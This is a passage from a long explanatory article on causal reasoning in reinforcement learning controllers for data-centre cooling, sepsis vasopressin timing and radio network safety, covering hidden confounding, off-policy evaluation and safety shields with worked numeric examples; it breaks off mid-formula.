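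Whether Google's controller counts as reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists BCOOLER among confirmed field cases but leaves out Google's system for lack of a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control, which also forecasts the results of actions and picks the best. Gamble and Gao's article doesn't use the term "reinforcement learning". However, Gao, who led the work, used it in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, and Luo and colleagues also apply it to the algorithm that the two systems share. BCOOLER, too, searches for the action with the best 15-minute forecast, so it is hard to see why only one system should qualify. The causal problem is the same under either name, because both systems need correct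 predictions for actions that the old controller did not take.

### Learning from the old controller's log alone

Unlike BCOOLER, the agent in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) learned only from the old controller's logs. In two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, the agent sets the fan speed and water valve of each of 10 or 11 cooling units. The logs covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other.

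Zhan and colleagues built knowledge of the room into their predictive model to make up for the narrow range of recorded actions. A graph links neighbouring sensors to one another and each cooling unit to the sensors near it. Server power and the temperature of the incoming water are separate inputs because the cooling units cannot change them. The model's predictions forwards and backwards in time must also agree, reflecting a symmetry in the underlying physics. Training penalizes the policy for moving far from the logged actions.

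The graph resembles a causal graph in that it encodes which units can affect which sensors. Adding it reduced prediction error, especially for predictions several steps ahead. However, it is meant to improve prediction from limited data and does not correct for hidden confounders.

Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limit into the reward. For a sensor at temperature T with a threshold of 25°C, the penalty is proportional to

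ln(1 + exp(T − 25)).

With T in degrees, this gives about 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at 28°C. The incentive to lower the temperature therefore grows as it rises, but a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh the penalty. On a small test installation with 22 servers, multiplying the penalty's weight by five or ten had little effect on energy use, and the temperature stayed within the limit each time.

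The data centre's operator added protection by letting the agent control only four cooling units per room at first, then six, and finally all of them. Relative to the servers' energy use, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than under their standard feedback controllers. Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation.

This is good evidence that offline learning can work on a real plant. The energy comparison is less reliable than BCOOLER's because it matched periods with similar server loads instead of alternating the controllers daily. In the longest comparison, the agent ran for 14 days and the standard controllers ran for the next 14.

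### A causal graph for a simulated building

*Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit causal graph, although so far only in simulation and for heating instead of cooling. Its agent switches a heat pump on and off to keep a building comfortable at low cost. The agent alternates between acting in a detailed simulation that stands in for the building and practising in a model learned from the resulting data.

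The agent's input consists of 19 numbers: the indoor temperature, plus the time and forecasts of weather and electricity prices. In the causal graph, arrows run from the heat pump to the next indoor temperature but not to the weather, the prices or the clock. Writing d for these outside conditions, d′ for their next values and a for the action, the assumption is

P(d′ | d, do(a)) = P(d′ | d).

The agent can therefore practise using the recorded weather and prices, and predict only the temperature. Earlier models that predicted everything could also get the weather wrong.

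Agents trained this way on five weeks of data outperformed model-free agents trained on 50 weeks. When both had ten weeks of data, the new method cut energy costs by 5.3% in the coldest fortnight and 17.0% in a spring fortnight. The causal assumption speeds up learning here, which could shorten the risky early period on a real plant.

The model is much less reliable for actions the agent did not take. Over one simulated day, its average temperature error was 0.08 or 0.19°C, depending on the measure, for actions in the training data, and 0.90 or 1.66°C for other actions. A filter with a margin as large as these errors would exclude much of a 21 to 24°C comfort range. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues penalize discomfort in the reward and suggest adding safety constraints later. They also gave the agent perfect forecasts, which no real building has.

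The model is called counterfactual because it replays a recorded day with different actions. It keeps that day's weather but doesn't infer unrecorded influences, so it can be used to estimate what different actions would do in the same weather, but not what they would have done on that particular day.

### Where deployments stand

By 2026, several companies were using learned cooling control in working data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 and reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average in one region. Meta was then extending the method to its other existing data centres. Meta trains the agent in a physics simulator, starting from recorded conditions, to avoid risky exploration.

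This simulator comes closer to a structural causal model than anything in BCOOLER. Its equations describe how weather, server load, equipment and settings produce temperatures and energy use, so it can calculate the results of untried settings. But Zhan and colleagues rejected simulators for their own rooms because accurate ones are hard to build and calibrate.

Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, reports that the data-centre company Equinix uses a reinforcement learning model to adjust airflow at several sites and is considering a wider rollout. One site in Frankfurt saves 900 megawatt-hours a year. A separate gateway checks each recommendation and blocks any that would take the site outside its safe operating range. The gateway also sends each rejection to the model, which learns to avoid similar recommendations.

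In March 2026, Phaidra, a company Gao co-founded, announced a method with CoreWeave and NVIDIA for controlling liquid cooling in AI data centres. Its agent measures how much power the servers draw and adjusts the coolant before they heat up. In production tests reported on the page for Singh and Levstik's *Semantic Blindness*, a Phaidra talk, temperatures overshot their targets by 75% to 80% less during sudden load increases than under well-tuned conventional control. Phaidra and CoreWeave were extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres.

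Other large firms are at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a joint proof of concept due to start in July 2026. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), warns that simplified assumptions about load inflate savings in simulation, and that learned controllers have performed worse in deployment as conditions changed. BCOOLER's engineers, for example, saw chillers lose efficiency as dirt built up and regain it at once after cleaning, and saw temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrated them.

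### What operators received as explanation

None of these accounts describes a tool that told operators why the agent chose a particular action. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Gao recalled reviewing the system's early recommendations with plant operators in Iowa. They thought the system had learned the wrong thing, but they tried its advice anyway and energy use fell. The result gave them a reason to trust the system but did not explain its choices. Operators later tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for new recommendations, which was one reason Google moved to direct control.

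At Equinix, direct control has further reduced what people see. Benitez says "dashboards are dead" because technicians have no time to look at them. Phaidra introduced Prism, an AI assistant for data-centre operators, in March 2026, but a system that answers operators' questions does not necessarily explain the controller's decisions accurately.

The researchers gave BCOOLER's managers some help in understanding the system as a whole. They had it predict over a fixed period instead of discounting future energy use, partly because managers found this easier to understand. They also studied its decisions afterward and explained some of its better strategies. For example, it often ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers by supplying them with colder water.

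BCOOLER sometimes set a chiller to 47°F, although the limit on the supply water was 45°F. This setting produced water at 45°F because the chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor that measured compliance. An operator who saw only the setpoint might reasonably have thought it was a mistake and overridden it.

BCOOLER's design would allow a more direct explanation, in which the system displays the limit, the prediction and the margin that ruled out each rejected candidate. In the worked example, C failed because the prediction plus the margin (44.5 + 0.8) exceeded the limit of 45. This explanation would be faithful because it shows the calculation that removed C. It could still mislead an operator about the plant, because a network whose predictions did not depend on the actions would produce equally precise figures.

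## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

BCOOLER could try settings that the old rules had never used, and its engineers could switch it off if it did badly. An agent that recommends drugs for critically ill patients cannot experiment as freely, so researchers train it offline on hospital records. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills more than 270,000 people a year in the United States. Doctors differ in how they treat it, so the records give a learning program a variety of decisions to compare.

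In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that organs receive too little blood. Doctors give fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. They start with norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, if the pressure stays low. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines recommend adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). The best time to add it is uncertain.

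### From the AI Clinician to OVISS

The best-known early system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. It sorted patients' recorded conditions into 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Its developers concluded from past records that the treatments it recommended were better on average than the doctors' own, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors.

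Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that critics found early systems of this kind recommended nonsensical actions and systematically under-treated patients with more severe sepsis. Hidden confounding could cause such under-treatment, because doctors give the most vasopressor to the patients who look worst, and the records may not fully capture how ill those patients look.

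In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of when doctors should start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained an agent on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested the rule it learned on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients in three external datasets covering 227 hospitals across the United States.

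Every hour, for up to 120 hours after the shock began, the agent chose whether or not to start vasopressin. Its state combined fixed facts, such as age, with 14 hourly features. These included blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, fluids received, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. If a measurement was missing, the last known value replaced it.

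According to The Bottom Line, the agent earned 1 point for each hour the patient survived and lost 20 if the patient died. The agent also earned 3 points if the SOFA score fell over the next six hours, and 1 point each for lower lactate, a rise in low blood pressure to at least 65 mmHg, and a lower norepinephrine dose.

This scheme gives death a finite penalty that other rewards can offset, as a heat penalty would for a ruined server. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20). With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, 22.8 points to 21.4, because discounting shrinks the late penalty from 20 points to 13. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, also warn that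 small repeated rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. No reward term directly counts the side effects of vasopressin.

From these data the agent learned Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The method, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly adjusts the estimates towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state an hour later and the maximum is over the two actions a′. The rule is to choose whichever action has the higher Q. If doctors never started vasopressin in some state, its Q there is an extrapolation, and the maximum favours extrapolations that are too high. The Bottom Line notes that OVISS had no penalty for choosing such unseen actions.

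### What OVISS measured

Under the learned rule, many more patients in the three external datasets would have received vasopressin, and usually earlier in the illness. All rows except the first show medians at the start of vasopressin.

| | Doctors' actual decisions | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
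| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The figures for the doctors describe treatment that patients received, while those for the rule describe recommendations that nobody saw at the time. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors started it, doctors started it in the recommended hour in only 14% of cases.

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether the doctors' action matched the rule's recommendation in each hour of each patient's stay. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found that matching was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

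All of these patients received usual care, and the odds ratio compares those whose care happened to match the rule with those whose care did not. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reported that earlier vasopressin cut the odds of death by 19% "compared with usual care", although no group of patients had received anything else. The same article quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, as saying that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

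The result also depended on choices in the analysis. When Kalimouttou and colleagues added hospital and unit characteristics for the largest external dataset, the odds ratio in that dataset was 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the overall ratio to 0.91 and widened the interval to include 1. The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. A treatment effect shouldn't depend on such details, but a learned rule might, because each change trains a different rule.

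They also evaluated three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. All three did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start treatment too late to be clinically relevant and suggest others, such as a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25. Without a comparison with these alternatives, the study can't show whether the agent learned anything more useful than to start vasopressin earlier.

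### Valuing a rule that nobody followed

For their second main result, Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation, to estimate that the learned rule would yield 31 more points of reward per patient than the doctors' decisions did (interval 15 to 52). In the 628 held-out patients from the Californian hospitals, the estimate was 15 more points (interval −48 to 129).

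Importance sampling weights each patient by how much likelier the recorded actions are under the new rule than under the doctors' own. A rule that always names one action has a probability of 1 for that action and 0 for the other. A single disagreement therefore removes the patient from the estimate. Suppose that doctors start vasopressin in 20% of cases at each of two decisions, and that three patients have these records:

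| Patient | What the rule recommends | What the doctors did | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wait, then start | Wait, then start | 1/0.8 × 1/0.2 = 6.25 | 20 |
| B | Wait both times | Wait both times | 1/0.8 × 1/0.8 = 1.56 | −10 |
| C | Start at once | Wait both times | 0 | 5 |

Dividing the weighted returns by the number of patients gives 36.5, which is higher than any patient's return. Weighted importance sampling instead divides by the sum of the weights, which gives a more sensible 14. But patient A accounts for 80% of that weight, and patient C for none. The Bottom Line objects that the method neglects cases where the rule and the doctors disagree, which are probably the difficult ones.

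The method has to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the records, which assumes that there is no hidden confounder. In the earlier hospital example, doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones without recording severity. An analyst who sees only that they treated half of all patients gives every treated patient a weight of 2. The correct weights are 1.25 for a severe case and 5 for a mild one, which would make the 40 severe and 10 mild treated patients count as 50 of each. With a weight of 2, the treated group stays 80% severe, and the treatment looks worse than it is.

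OVISS had no data on the source of the infection or on how soon doctors controlled it. Murray and colleagues also list antibiotics and other vasopressors as missing influences. They criticize defining the state by current values alone, since one patient may be improving while another with the same blood pressure is getting worse. If doctors respond to that trend, it acts as a hidden confounder.

Evaluation methods that avoid these weights also have problems. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose daily steroid doses from the records of 3,070 patients. They used a fitted Q-function to estimate each policy's return, and got 1.94 for the agent and 1.84 for the doctors. The reward was +1 for survival, −1 for death and at most 0.15 a day for improvement, over no more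 than seven days. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the doctors' average return could not have exceeded about 1.3, even if every patient had earned the maximum every day. Unless the published reward omits a scaling factor, the evaluation overestimated the return of the doctors' policy, the only one whose results were in the records, so its estimate for the agent deserves little trust.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

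The E-value measures how easily hidden confounding could account for a result. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything the analysis adjusts for, to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

OVISS reported an odds ratio below 1, so the calculation needs two preliminary steps. Inverting the ratio gives 1/0.81 = 1.235. Because death was common, an odds ratio exaggerates the corresponding risk ratio, and the usual approximation is to take the square root, which gives 1.11. Then

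E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46.

Kalimouttou and colleagues report the same figure. A hidden cause could therefore remove the result entirely if it were 1.46 times as common where care matched the rule and cut the risk of death by the same factor. Unequal ratios, such as 1.2 and 2.5, would also be enough, because ratios a and b can together produce a false risk ratio of up to ab/(a + b − 1), here 3/2.7 = 1.11. Applying the formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, an odds ratio of 0.91, gives only 1.27, and a hidden cause of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

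The paper describes the threat as a hidden cause that increases both agreement with the rule and mortality, but such a cause would make the rule look worse than it is. The worrying kind of hidden cause would exaggerate the rule's benefit by making agreement more likely and death less likely, as an attentive medical team might. Kalimouttou and colleagues recognize this possibility elsewhere, noting that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

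They also ran two tests in which a sound analysis should find no effect. In the first, they checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and the odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). In the second, they replaced the learned rule with starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, and the odds ratio for mortality was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Both intervals include 1, but they also include 1.235, so neither test could rule out a bias as large as the study's main finding. The first test is also a weak check for confounding, because severity of illness or attentive care would hardly affect whether a patient dies in an odd or an even hour.

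de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, gives another reason for caution. In 155 patients at one hospital, deaths were less common when doctors followed the local protocol, which was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when they departed from it. This protocol forbids many of the early starts that OVISS recommends, yet following either rule went with better survival. The two rules agree about many patients, so both results could be causal. But patients whose care follows any rule may also differ from the rest in ways that the records miss, and de Nadal does not infer causation.

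### Methods that allow for a hidden cause

An E-value assumes the hidden cause acts on a single exposure, but doctors treating sepsis make decisions every hour. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) develops worst-case bounds for repeated decisions. The method assumes that, among patients with the same record, a hidden variable can change the odds that doctors choose one action over another by at most a factor of Γ. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For larger values, the method computes the worst return a policy could have.

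In the hospital example, judging from the records, 30% of patients would die if nobody received treatment, which is within the limit of 35%. A death rate of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. If Γ is 2, the treated half could have had odds of up to 0.86 without treatment, which is a death rate of 46%. The worst case for all patients is (30 + 46)/2 = 38%, which exceeds the limit, so the policy fails. It would pass only if Γ were below about 1.56. Severity actually changed the doctors' odds of treating by a factor of 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, and the true death rate without treatment was 45%. Someone who knows how the doctors decide has to supply Γ, because it can't be determined from the records.

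The bounds widen quickly when a hidden cause can affect every decision. If it shifts the odds of treatment by only 10% each hour, the odds of one course of treatment against its opposite can shift over a day by a factor of 1.1²⁴, or almost ten. Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at each decision can badly bias an evaluation. To get useful bounds, they assume the hidden cause affects only one decision. In simulations of sepsis care and of interventions for autistic children, the bounds overturned some conclusions from ordinary evaluation and confirmed others. This single-decision assumption would be hard to defend for OVISS, where doctors reconsider vasopressin every hour and may respond to unrecorded signs each time.

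*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), by Pace, Yèche and colleagues, presents a method that doesn't require a value for Γ. They train several models that fit the records equally well but make different assumptions about the hidden variable. They call the models' disagreement about an action's value "delphic" uncertainty, and training penalizes actions for which it is high. Unlike BCOOLER's ten networks, which could all share an error due to confounding, these models differ in what they assume about the confounder.

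Two models are enough to show the effect on the hospital's choice. One assumes no hidden confounder, and the other is the true model, which includes severity. Both reproduce the records exactly.

| Policy | Deaths, no hidden confounder | Deaths, hidden severity | Mean | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 42% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| Treat no one | 30% | 45% | 37.5% | 45% |
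| Let the doctors choose | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The penalty favours the doctors' existing practice, because the records show its death rate directly and every model has to reproduce it. This is prudent, but the agent can miss a better policy, such as treating everyone. The method's protection also depends on which models are trained. If none of them resembles the truth, they can all give the same wrong answer. Pace and colleagues reported improvements over other offline methods on a simulated sepsis benchmark. They also applied their method to real intensive-care records, but only the simulation can show whether the learned policy would have done better.

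An analyst can sometimes recover the answer itself from a recorded *proxy*, a variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden cause. Suppose that nurses note a grey complexion in 90% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among 500 treated patients, 380 have the note. If x of them are severe, then 0.9x + 0.2(500 − x) = 380, so x is 400. Of the 210 treated patients who died, 182 have the note, and the same calculation gives 200 severe cases. Half of the treated severe patients therefore died, which is correct, and the analyst can find the other death rates in the same way.

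This calculation requires the note to depend only on severity, not on the treatment or the outcome. It also requires knowing how often the note appears in severe and mild cases. A second proxy can replace that knowledge if the two proxies are linked only through severity and are informative enough to distinguish its levels. Both conditions are much harder to meet when the hidden causes include the type of infection, the timing of antibiotics and how attentive the staff were.

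An *instrument* is a variable that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Hospital habits affect when patients get vasopressin, but they may not be a valid instrument because the hospitals differed in other ways too. Doctors in the Pittsburgh system that supplied the largest OVISS dataset typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.14 in the Californian hospitals. But 75% of the Pittsburgh patients also needed a ventilator at some point, compared with 35% in California.

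Random assignment is a much better instrument, even when doctors are free to ignore it. Suppose assignment to early treatment raises the share of patients who start early from 30% to 80% and lowers mortality from 40% to 39%. If assignment affects deaths only through the treatment, and never makes a doctor do the opposite, the fall of one percentage point must come from the half of patients whose treatment changed, so early treatment lowered their mortality by two percentage points. Assigning each patient once can identify the effect of an overall strategy, but not the effect of each hourly decision.

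### Randomized trials of earlier vasopressin

Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) describes a trial, reported in October 2026, in which researchers at Intermountain Health, a hospital group, compared early with late vasopressin in 3,959 adults. The trial ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025. Over 28 days, the researchers found no significant difference in survival, time in hospital or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that neither mortality nor other outcomes improved.

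The hospitals switched between two strategies in a random order. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* called for starting vasopressin when the combined dose of other vasopressors was equivalent to 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. Doctors could choose another threshold for a patient or not use vasopressin.

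The trial did not test the OVISS rule, which uses many features of each patient, but the trial's two thresholds lie on either side of the median doses in OVISS, 0.37 for the doctors and 0.20 for the rule. If most patients benefited simply from starting sooner, the trial should have shown at least part of that benefit, though doctors' departures from the assigned strategy would have diluted it. The rule might still help by picking the right moment for each patient, which a comparison of fixed thresholds can't exclude. Hidden confounding is now the simpler explanation for the 0.81. Earlier trials also gave little reason to expect a large effect. Murray and colleagues cite pooled results in which vasopressin and similar drugs had a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

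Another trial may help separate the effect of timing from confounding. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that plans to enrol 300 patients. Software in the hospital's electronic record randomly assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin, with the timing based on their norepinephrine dose. The pilot mainly aims to show that the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. The same set-up could later compare a learned rule with a fixed threshold.

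The OVISS researchers planned to introduce their model in clinical settings and then expand it nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. But Sivaraman and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no system recommending sepsis treatments had entered clinical practice. They attributed this to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about learned fluid strategies, for which most of the evidence still comes from past records.

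### Dose limits, vetoes and explanations

OVISS avoids the question of a maximum dose because its agent decides only whether to start. Someone else has to choose the dose and decide when to stop. The steroid agent of Zhang and colleagues does choose doses, in steps of 50 mg up to 400 mg a day, but its last option is "more than 400 mg", with no upper limit. Its training method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records. This discourages unfamiliar treatment, whether or not it is dangerous. If doctors often gave a harmful dose, the harm would lower that dose's estimated value only as far as it showed up in the reward.

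Neither agent has a separate limit on side effects, which for vasopressin can include loss of blood supply to the fingers or gut. Among the 57 patients in de Nadal's study whose doctors departed from the protocol, 47% of those who started vasopressin early developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 13% of those whose doctors withheld it despite a high norepinephrine dose. The subgroup is too small to show that early treatment was the cause. Still, a rule that almost triples the number of patients on a drug should include a way to count the drug's harms.

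In practice, the safeguard is that doctors can veto the agent's decisions. The Bottom Line favours testing such an agent at the bedside with a person checking that its decisions are not dangerous. A veto lets doctors use information the agent can't observe, such as a heart scan or the patient's appearance. It also means patients are treated under a mixture of the agent's policy and the doctors', so an evaluation of the agent alone does not describe the care they receive. If engineers later retrain the agent on these patients' data, the unrecorded reasons for the vetoes become hidden confounders, like the open door in the technician example.

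OVISS provides explanations using SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. The four most influential inputs were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. A doctor can check whether this list is medically plausible, but it doesn't show that starting vasopressin at a particular lactate level helps patients. Zhang and colleagues explicitly interpret their SHAP values as describing the learned policy, not the effects of treatment. Gender was among their agent's key inputs, which is useful to know before using the agent, even though SHAP can't show whether steroids work differently in men and women.

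Sivaraman and colleagues studied how doctors use such information by observing and interviewing six intensive-care teams and asking 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding on complex sepsis cases. The displays combined eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. Some kinds helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, while others led them to consider alternatives or to prefer a plan. Physicians valued information that added to what they already knew and fitted their current goals. These results concern reasoning in test cases, so they don't show whether patients would do better. In earlier research on decisions with AI advice, Sivaraman and colleagues found that explanations had mixed and inconsistent effects on how much people relied on the advice and how well they decided.

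One of the displays lets a physician select a treatment plan and see the patient's predicted risk of needing a second-line drug under it, along with how often similar patients received that plan. A low frequency is a useful warning that the plan has little support in the records. The risk is easier to misread. A physician comparing two plans wants to know what would happen if she chose each of them. If the model has learned only which outcomes followed which plans, and has not corrected for doctors' reasons for choosing them, the predicted risk reflects an association in the records, which may differ from the effect of choosing the plan.

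## Learning the safe operating region of a radio network

Some controllers in a mobile phone network act within a second, too fast for a person to veto each decision as a doctor can veto an agent's advice. The radio access network links phones to the operator's central systems through base stations. In a *cloud* radio access network, shared servers do much of the processing that used to run on equipment at each mast. The operator can give a busy base station more computing power and cut it elsewhere, but any change might break a service limit, such as a minimum data rate. Because the settings interact, nobody knows in advance exactly which combinations are safe.

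### Shields and safe sets

The standard way to keep a learning agent within its limits is a *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

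These ranges are the safety model. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent learns for itself. If the agent opens the valve when the tank contains 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close, which would fill the tank. From 93 litres, the worst case is 99, which is allowed. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing it below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

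At 94 litres with the valve just opened, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the controller can no longer rule out an overflow. The *safe set* contains only those states from which the controller can avoid a violation indefinitely, whatever the environment does within the model. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, write the filter as a simple test. If F(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in state s, then

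- if F(s, a) lies entirely inside the safe set, the shield lets a through;
- otherwise, it substitutes an action that passes the test.

If the system starts in the safe set and the model covers everything the environment can do, the limit holds on every run, both during and after learning, whatever the learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation can occur only after the environment does something the model excludes. For example, if higher water pressure raised the inflow to 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5 litres.

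Engineers have tried to learn the model of a radio network from data, because the network has no such simple list of flow rates. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021) groups recorded network states into bins, estimates how actions move the network between them, and blocks actions that would break the operator's rule. If no safe course of action exists, the operator has to relax the rule.

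In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in simulated tasks that shields built from estimated probabilities often missed the required level of safety when data were limited. They instead put an interval around each probability and plan for the worst value in it, which restores the safety guarantee with high confidence. For example, if an action never caused an overload in 100 trials, the 95% interval for its probability still reaches 3.6%. No amount of data brings this upper limit to zero, so an engineer who wants to treat an overload as impossible has to assume that it is.

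To learn the intervals, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state of a simulator. An operator cannot do this on a network that is serving customers. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead updates the model during training, so the earliest shields are based on little data.

### Growing a safe region from a causal graph

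*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents COL, a method that starts from a causal graph instead of a model of how the network changes over time. COL finds a region of safe settings, within which a separate reinforcement learning agent could later look for the best ones.

The operator's limits together form a *specification*, such as "throughput stays above 5 Mbit/s for the next 20 measurements". A combination of settings u is safe if

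P(specification holds | do(U = u)) ≥ δ,

where δ is the required probability. The graph has 220 variables and 367 arrows and covers four base stations. Its variables include outside influences such as traffic, hidden states such as radio conditions, the settings, and the measurements that the specification limits. Hammar and colleagues drew it from their knowledge of how the network was configured.

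COL then works as follows.

1. It monitors the network without intervening.
2. It uses the graph to find which settings have identifiable effects, and estimates those effects from the records. For the effect of a computing allocation c on power use, it averages over the previous allocation c′, which may influence both: P(power | do(c)) = Σ P(power | c, c′) P(c′). Settings with an estimated probability of at least δ form the initial region.
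3. It uses these estimates as the starting point, or *causal prior*, for a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives every setting an estimate m and a standard deviation s, and assumes that similar settings have similar effects.
4. Within the region, it tries the setting with the largest s per unit of cost, monitors the result and updates the model.
5. It redraws the region to include every setting for which m − κ ≥ δ, where the margin κ is a multiple of s. It then returns to step 4 until it has used up its budget.

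A hypothetical example with δ = 0.8 shows how the region grows.

| Processor cores | Estimate m | Margin κ | m − κ | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | No |

If all trials cost the same, COL tries 1.2 cores, the most uncertain setting it may use. If that trial meets the specification, the model also becomes more confident about 1.5 cores. Once the margin for 1.5 cores falls below 0.10, that setting joins the safe region.

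### What the proof guarantees

Hammar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least α, every setting in the estimated region is safe, meaning that it meets the specification with probability at least δ. Their main experiments used δ = 0.8 and α = 0.7. A setting could therefore count as safe while breaking the specification one time in five, and there could be a 30% chance that the region included settings that broke it more often. A shield with a correct model gives a much stronger guarantee.

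The proof assumes that the network does not change, that measurement noise is bounded, and that the error in the initial estimates is smooth. A bound B limits how large and how jagged this error can be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive such a bound from what they know about the system they are controlling. In their experiments, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations.

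The margin in the proof is also very wide. It is κ = s√β, with

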